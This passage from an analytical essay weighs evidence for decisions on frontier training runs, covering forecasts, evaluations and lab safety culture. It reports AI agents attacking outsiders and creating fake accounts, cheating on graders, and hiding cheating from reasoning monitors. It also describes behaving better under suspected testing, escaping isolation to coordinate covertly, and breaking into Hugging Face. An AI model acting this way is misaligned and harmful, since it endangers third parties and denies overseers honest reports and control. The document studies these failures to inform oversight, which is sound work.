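A lab at double speed therefore multiplies its effective compute by about 81 in a year, and not by 18.

If the supply of chips still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of algorithmic progress in one. According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much would be, allowing for algorithmic progress two to three times as fast as before. Cotra is a researcher at METR but did not work on the METR study of Anthropic that she discusses. In a simple model where research depends equally on labour and on computation for experiments, speeding it up threefold with the same computation takes 3² = 9 times the labour, and speeding it up twofold takes four times. Good ideas also become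 harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models.

These figures are very uncertain, but they show that a lab which waits for progress to double gets its warning late. By then its researchers may already be working several times faster, and the next model may be nearly finished.

### What a judge can know in time

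| Evidence | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The planned computation and a loss curve from small models | Before training | Says little about particular abilities |
| The present model's results on tasks easier than the dangerous ones | Before training | Models outgrow the tasks |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Before training | Small samples, and people misjudge their own speed |
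| The rate of progress over a year | After several new models exist | The answer depends on which models and tests one compares |
| The cause of a speed-up | Later still | Computation, staff and AI assistance all grow together |

Anthropic's judgement of February 2026 relied on the weaker kinds of early evidence. Its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, and according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it, and asked for more early-warning indicators. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because nobody had publicly reported the model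 automating an important field since its release, which can't be known when deciding whether to start a training run.

The problem got worse over the summer. Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported the same problem with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), writing that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

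METR also spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, trying to measure the acceleration at Anthropic directly. It had internal performance data on released and unreleased models and figures on computation and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. On the policy's arithmetic, 1.1 would mean an 11-fold gain in a year, 1.4 a 22-fold gain and 2.9 a nearly 600-fold gain. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

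This is probably the best measurement of its kind, but it can't show whether the acceleration at Anthropic was above or below a factor of two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the measurement.

This much uncertainty lets a company choose what to emphasize. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A factor of 1.97 means a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2, and that difference matters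 only if the threshold is treated as a sharp line.

The policy does contain a remedy, because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. Anthropic based its November decision on such an expectation. A few days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Expecting a doubling is the more useful criterion for a decision about training, because a company that uses its forecasts this way can act before the measurements are conclusive.

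### How good the forecasts have been

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

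| What Todd compared | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
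| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He attributes his misses partly to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between that trend and the old one, and the faster trend continued. He also misread the early part of the curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A judge who sees a model fail a dangerous task 96% of the time could easily make the same mistake.

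Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks his prediction of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. One-year forecasts have also been fairly accurate. In a survey covering 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills and the one closest to a dangerous ability, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

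Todd and Epoch AI scored predictions about the whole field on a given date. A developer predicting its own next run should do better because it knows much more, including the planned computation and the results of its small experiments. But developers rarely publish their forecasts in advance, so there is little track record to support this.

The errors also lean in one direction, so a judge can correct for them. Most forecasters predicted gains in task length about eight months too late. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, it grows about 5.7-fold in eight months, which is nearly all of the sixfold buffer Anthropic once used. A lab that wants protection against forecasting errors as large as the recent ones would need a larger buffer than that.

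### Whether checkpoints can catch a surprise

A trend can also break. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists, among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models, the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Propensities are what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. A larger model might therefore be more likely to try to deceive its developers, as well as better at it, so the present model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how the larger one will behave than it appears.

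Defenders of scaling can reply that a lab doesn't need a perfect forecast, because it can test checkpoints and stop if something unexpected appears. This reply is good but incomplete. A checkpoint comes from the actual run, with the same data and design, so the lab has to predict only the last part of the training. In the example above, it would be forecasting across a factor of 2.5 instead of 10.

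But a pretraining checkpoint is usually weaker than the finished model. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run performs worse than a finished model trained with the same amount of computation. It also hasn't had post-training. To find out what the checkpoint could do, the lab has to give it at least a quick version of both steps, and the result is still only a lower bound on its abilities. A sudden change during reinforcement learning would come after the last pretraining checkpoint.

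Tests must also be able to detect an increase in capability, and finish in time. If the present model already gets nearly full marks, a far more capable checkpoint will too. A laboratory trial that takes months can't guide a run that takes weeks unless the lab is willing to leave its chips idle. Thieves could steal a checkpoint that fails a test, so the lab needs the larger model's security in place before it runs the test meant to show whether that security is necessary.

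Checkpoints are most useful when the lab writes down its forecast before the run, with a range for each test and the action it will take if a result falls outside that range. An unexpectedly high score then counts as evidence that the lab doesn't understand the run, even if the model is still below every threshold. Without a written forecast, staff under pressure to finish can explain almost any result as roughly what they expected.

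## Testing the model that already exists

Forecasts of the next model start from measurements of the current one. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities and behaviour before anyone inside or outside the company uses it. Companies run these tests mainly to decide whether to use a model internally or release it publicly, but the results are also the best evidence available for deciding whether to train a larger model.

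Some tests measure what a model can do when someone pushes it, and others measure what it tends to do when left to work. Ability matters most if a criminal gets hold of the model, while tendencies matter even if every user is honest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model found its own way into a practice company network that had no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an ordinary security exercise that staff gave the model before its public release. The model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

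### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation begins by specifying who might use the model to do harm, what they would do, and what stops them now. In biology, a common worry is that a chatbot could teach someone with little laboratory experience to produce a dangerous virus. Models outperform experts on written tests of biology, but those tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied 153 novices working in a real laboratory, in the largest public trial of this kind.

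Testers can't ethically test the dangerous act itself, so they next need to choose harmless tasks that require the same skills. Hong and colleagues set five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and keeping cells alive. Their main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

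Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They switch off safeguards, supply good tools and allow long runs and many attempts. Repeated attempts make a large difference. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training in using AI models, and could then use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters.

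A score also needs a baseline, usually an earlier model's score or the results of people working without the model. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, and the staff who graded the work did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

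AI made no significant difference to the main result, but almost everyone failed, which left little to compare. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. AI appeared to help more on other measures. Participants who had it were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI having slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

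A lab then has to compare the result with a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, which roughly describes these participants, but it contains no number, and Hong and colleagues note that nobody agrees on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. If 1,000 people attempt a task and 5% would succeed without AI, a 1.4-fold increase means 20 more successes, and a 2.62-fold increase means 81 more. Real attempts would probably succeed less often, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A better trial would not settle whether 20 more successes are acceptable, because that depends on the standard of risk.

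Finally, outsiders should repeat the test or at least examine the records. Evaluators placed inside a company can see more than those who receive only a finished model, but even a request for records can expose mistakes. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had missed a set of transcripts and discovered them only while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

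### The test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's most alarming evidence about what models tend to do came from a test of ability that went wrong. In July 2026, its staff asked Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They left internet access on, as was their standard practice then, and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed, but AISI (2026) called it a serious incident.

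Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode for AISI without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model resume the task, and separately asked it about the situation.

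After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued to attack, or to prepare an attack, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. Five other models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

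This result undermines one easy-to-run kind of test, in which evaluators describe a situation and ask the model whether an action would be harmful or out of bounds. Mythos 5 would usually have passed such a test if given a few of the added statements.

The model's written reasoning was unreliable too. It treated a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers often keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument like this, all of which favoured continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they have little information about the training. Whatever the cause, this matters for testers because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept its bad arguments.

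To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, several times each. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
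| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A judge should worry more about GPT-5.5's score, because a more capable successor may be able to make an attack work.

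### How often agents cheat

Agents can cheat on almost any task, while most never have occasion to attack a stranger. The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines a model's rate as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

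GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the company that made a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats. The nearly eightyfold difference between the lowest and highest rates is good evidence that a capable model can avoid heavy cheating.

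An average can hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in one run in five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score

20% ÷ 25 = 0.8%

If that scenario resembles the work a lab plans to give its agents, the 20% matters more than the 0.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are representative.

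Results for one kind of misbehaviour don't carry over to another. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 500 simulated runs, but it cheated in 11.4% of 475 runs in the institute's tests of hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Routine monitoring could have caught every case in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that draws partly on an outside evaluator's own tests, because no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs.

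### What a clean result proves

Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. To see how much this proves, suppose that the runs were independent and that the model has a true failure rate of p. The chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

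(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A true rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures over a million tasks. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs are too few to show it. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass a test of 300 runs about 74% of the time, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. A lab that wants to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 clean runs. It may have enough compute for that, but it would have trouble inventing enough different situations, and repeating the same ones adds much less information. AISI's 300 runs consisted of 100 scenarios run three times each. If the three repeats of a scenario always came out the same way, AISI had only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from about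 1% to about 3%.

For the same reason, small differences between good scores mean little. Mythos 5.1 failed once in 300 runs, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1.6%, compared with 1% for Opus 5.5. That difference is not a good reason to choose one model over the other.

Graders also miss failures. The US standards agency NIST used software to find successful cheating in old test records and had people confirm those cases, but warned that the software might have missed others. If a grader catches only four in five failures, the 1% limit becomes about 1.25%.

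All these figures assume that real tasks resemble the test. AISI designed its scenarios to elicit attacks from models, and most office work does not encourage them, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But a million real tasks will include situations that no tester imagined. A clean result therefore supports a claim only about the kind of situation tested, and the number of runs limits how small a failure rate it can rule out. Three hundred runs are far too few when a single failure could kill many people.

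### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice that someone may be testing them, which can skew the results in either direction. A model may misbehave more than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and so nobody can get hurt, or behave better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

GPT-6 Astra is an extreme case of a model being suspicious of its surroundings. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% rate of attempted attacks may therefore overestimate how often it would attempt them on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left this model out of their main analysis of the replays but argue that evaluators should still treat such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while insisting that the person was simulated. OpenAI also found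 signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, a model might treat real consequences as imaginary in about 7,600 of every million internal tasks.

The newer Claude models raise the opposite problem, since they may behave better because they suspect a test. Mythos 5 considered whether the exercise might be testing its conduct in only 2% of its runs. Later Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked far less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being evaluated. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit training, which seems right for now because either explanation would produce the same scores.

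Testers can read the model's private reasoning and count how often it mentions a test, as AISI did, and then rely on the runs where it doesn't. This leaves less data. If a model mentioned a test in 200 of 300 clean runs, the other 100 would support an upper limit of only about 3%. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Testers can make simulations more realistic, but realism conflicts with safety. Access to the real internet made the July test realistic, but it also allowed someone outside the exercise to become a target. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and it simulated everything when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside the exercise could get hurt, but the model recognized the simulation most of the time.

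### Abilities the testers failed to draw out

A low score on a test of ability may mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't bring out its full ability. In the biology trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse, and models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific materials. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that extra use alone wouldn't have helped. Skilled users might still have got better results from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

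Behavioural tests can understate a problem in the same way. In AISI's exercises, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of working memory in 153 of 200 runs. Its 8% rate of attempted attacks could have been higher with more memory.

Testers respond by removing the obstacles they know of. AISI switched off the filters against hacking and let almost all the models reason for as long as their settings allowed. A lab can go further by training the model on the dangerous task itself, giving it better tools and hiring experts to work with it. The training is especially helpful if a model deliberately holds back, because it rewards the model for showing what it can do. These steps can only raise the known minimum of the model's abilities, which is one more reason for a safety buffer.

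Cheating causes the opposite error. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have an ability it lacks. The institute found cheating in all of its tests of ability. Staff therefore have to check how the model reached an answer before counting it, although finding an unexpected way round a test also shows some skill.

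### Results that don't carry over to the next model

Even a perfect evaluation describes only the model it tested. Anthropic made a similar point about its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it in April, the company clarified that certain passages concerned only risks from faults like those it had already found in the model, not all future risks from misaligned models.

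OpenAI's models show that a clean result on one model can be a poor guide to its successors. GPT-5.5 attempted no attacks in 500 runs, which puts an upper limit of about 0.6% on its rate of attempts. Its successor GPT-5.6 Sol attempted them in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. AISI's researchers think practical obstacles may partly explain the increase, because GPT-5.5 had mostly stopped where it saw no way to succeed. The models' awareness of the simulation complicates the comparison, but a judge who had used GPT-5.5's rate to predict its successors' rates would have underestimated them by a factor of at least ten.

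The rate fell from 60% in Mythos 5 to 0.3% in Mythos 5.1, and at least part of that drop may be real improvement. So a bad result doesn't prove that the next model will behave badly, if the lab can identify what it changed and show that the change worked.

Abilities carry over to a larger model more predictably than tendencies do. If the present model can break into a well-defended network, a larger one almost certainly can too. A failure by the present model is much weaker evidence that a larger one would also fail, particularly if the present model came close.

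Testers reply that they never meant one model's result to apply to the next. They repeat the same tests on each generation, examine whether a model stopped and why, and test checkpoints during the run. This is the right method, but its most useful results come after the larger run has begun.

### Which results should affect the decision

For a proposed run, test results deserve weight roughly as follows. The standard of risk still determines how much evidence is enough.

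| Test result for the present model | Bearing on a larger run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It fails even the easier parts of a dangerous task, with safeguards off and after outsiders have tried to draw out more | For | There is still some distance to the dangerous level |
| It refuses harmful shortcuts that it could have taken, in runs where it shows no suspicion of a test | For | Restraint is likelier to survive a gain in ability than failure is |
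| It completes a dangerous task with safeguards off | Against, until the lab has protections ready for a stronger model | The larger model will very probably have the same ability |
| It attacks or deceives outsiders, even in a world it calls simulated | Against, until the lab has found and corrected the cause | Models make the same mistake about the real world |
| It avoids harm mainly because of practical obstacles | Against | A stronger model may overcome them |
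| It shows no catastrophic failure in a few hundred runs | Neither | The runs can't exclude rates that would be unacceptable |
| It gives no significant help in a trial where nearly everyone fails | Neither | The trial could easily have missed a large effect |
| It says, when asked, that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds | Neither | Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it gave this answer |

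Claude Opus 5.5 had a clean record in AISI's simulated exercises and mostly gave good reasons for stopping, but it often suspected that someone was testing its conduct, and it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. A judge could reasonably count this as weak evidence in favour of training a successor. The evidence would be much stronger if AISI found the same restraint in several hundred varied runs where the model didn't suspect a test.

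## How a lab's way of working changes the risk of a run

Before a larger run, a lab's working habits may be as informative about the risk as its test results, because the tests cover an existing model and much the same people, with much the same habits, will build the next one. Even if two labs plan runs of equal size using the same published methods, one run could be several times more dangerous because that lab doesn't check its training code or listen to engineers who report something odd.

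### What safety culture is

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, and in 1991 they defined it by whether safety issues get the attention their importance deserves, ahead of everything else.

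The conflict matters in this definition because almost any company is careful when care requires no sacrifice. Observers learn more from how a lab responds when a junior engineer asks for one more day of checks the day before a launch.

A lab's written procedures may not reflect how it works. A lab can have an excellent plan for stopping a run but staff who have never dared to use it, while another lab with few written rules stops runs often because its staff expect it to. When OpenAI reviewed the failures of summer 2026, it already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it decided to strengthen both the plan and how staff carry it out.

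Staff survey answers can differ from how a lab works in practice, because an employee may sincerely agree that anyone can halt a run without ever having seen anyone do it. Measuring culture well is a separate problem, which matters only if culture changes the risk.

### The case that risk depends on the builders

Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do, and is not fixed as if they were rolling "grim cosmic dice." He points to careful training, a willingness to hold a model back, safeguards against misuse, how developers test those safeguards, and their ability to look inside the model. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

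The same training run carries a different risk at different labs, even if every lab has read the same research, because the risk depends on how well people do their work. Dangerous behaviour in a model often has a cause in its training, such as a reward that reinforces cheating. People choose the rewards and can check them. If they miss a flaw, they can still find it by testing the model and reading its reasoning, and then correct it or leave the model unused. Somebody has to do each of these steps well, often under time pressure and with a commercial reason to skip it.

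The test results fit this argument. Cheating rates differ nearly eightyfold between capable models, and the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% to 0.3% between two versions of Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides more direct evidence. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems in similar hacking tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get.

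OpenAI had all of this before the incident but left it out of the test, partly to measure the models' full ability. Even so, with the same model, a decision about the set-up changed one measure of danger about a hundredfold.

### Mistakes in setting up a run

Many teams contribute tasks and grading programs to a frontier training run, and a small mistake by one of them can teach the model something nobody intended. For example, labs monitor the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), for signs of misbehaviour, but if training penalises the model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. Labs therefore generally try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

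*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Its figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the graders could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

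If the amount of cheating rose in line with those features, every 100 cases at the start became 126 at the end. The number of silent cases then went from about 11 to

0.364 × 126 ≈ 46

Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while silent cheating roughly quadrupled.

Other leading labs have made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller error of this type. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had used a new automated system and discovered that it had graded the reasoning of several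 released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less revealing, and Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with its analysis.

Since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all made this mistake, a single occurrence is poor evidence against any of them. How long the mistake lasts and whether it comes back are better evidence. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, guesses that somebody at Anthropic could have noticed the larger fault in a few hours, and that a process to prevent it would have taken one person a couple of weeks to build. One suggestion is to inspect 100 random samples of exactly what the graders see. With 8% of samples affected, the chance of finding at least one is

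1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automated test, which involves altering only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

Redwood describes its own account of the cause as wild speculation. It suspects that many groups built training tasks independently and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It doesn't regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's argument about risk did not rely much on readable reasoning at the time. That is a fair reason for giving the issue low priority, but it does less to excuse Anthropic for repeating the failure.

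### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 shows what can happen after a flaw gets into a model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' conduct for METR during six days on OpenAI's premises (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and pooled their work on ways to fool the program that scored their hacking test. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

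METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so the evidence about what staff knew comes from OpenAI's technical report. The agents communicated through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | One team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
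| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the research network | Responders to an alert traced the scanning to the hacking test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and began closing known gaps |
| 7–8 July | Built a new message board and got back online | Restarted the hacking tests |
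| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19 July | Took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | Received an alert, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI missed some warnings because nobody was checking for them. It had programs that monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it didn't run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A later review also found that complicated cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it.

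The test results contained a cruder clue. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anyone who had asked why so many tasks had gone unsolved might have found the broken ones that were pushing agents towards cheating.

Other warnings reached people who did not stop the work. The on-call advice of 27 June not to stop may have been reasonable at the time, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe networks, and OpenAI does not suggest that anyone pressured the staff concerned. But the responders had already identified the message board, and eight days later the leaders who handled the outage did not know that it existed or why it mattered. The break-in came 14 days after that advice and more than six weeks after the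 first team saw the warning signs, so OpenAI had enough time to act, but the information didn't reach the people who could have used it.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. People will learn more about the culture from how staff handle an ambiguous alert that threatens an expensive run than from the written rule. In late August, OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests, a sign of change that required a greater sacrifice than writing rules.

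Unreported incidents increase the risk of later runs, including those at other companies. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, but other developers can do this only if they hear the details. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. However, a company can log only the incidents it notices. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible.

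Outside investigators also have reasons to be gentle. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this worry influenced their judgement during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

### A simple model of two labs

A small model makes it possible to compare these failures. Suppose that a planned run can cause serious harm only if training leaves a dangerous flaw in the model, and the lab then either misses the flaw or finds it and carries on regardless:

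harm = flaw × (missed + caught × ignored)

Here "flaw" is the chance that training produces the flaw, "missed" is the chance that the lab doesn't find it, "caught" is the chance that the lab does, and "ignored" is the chance that the lab continues anyway after finding it. Lab A is hurried and Lab B is careful. The numbers are invented.

Lab A: 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.13

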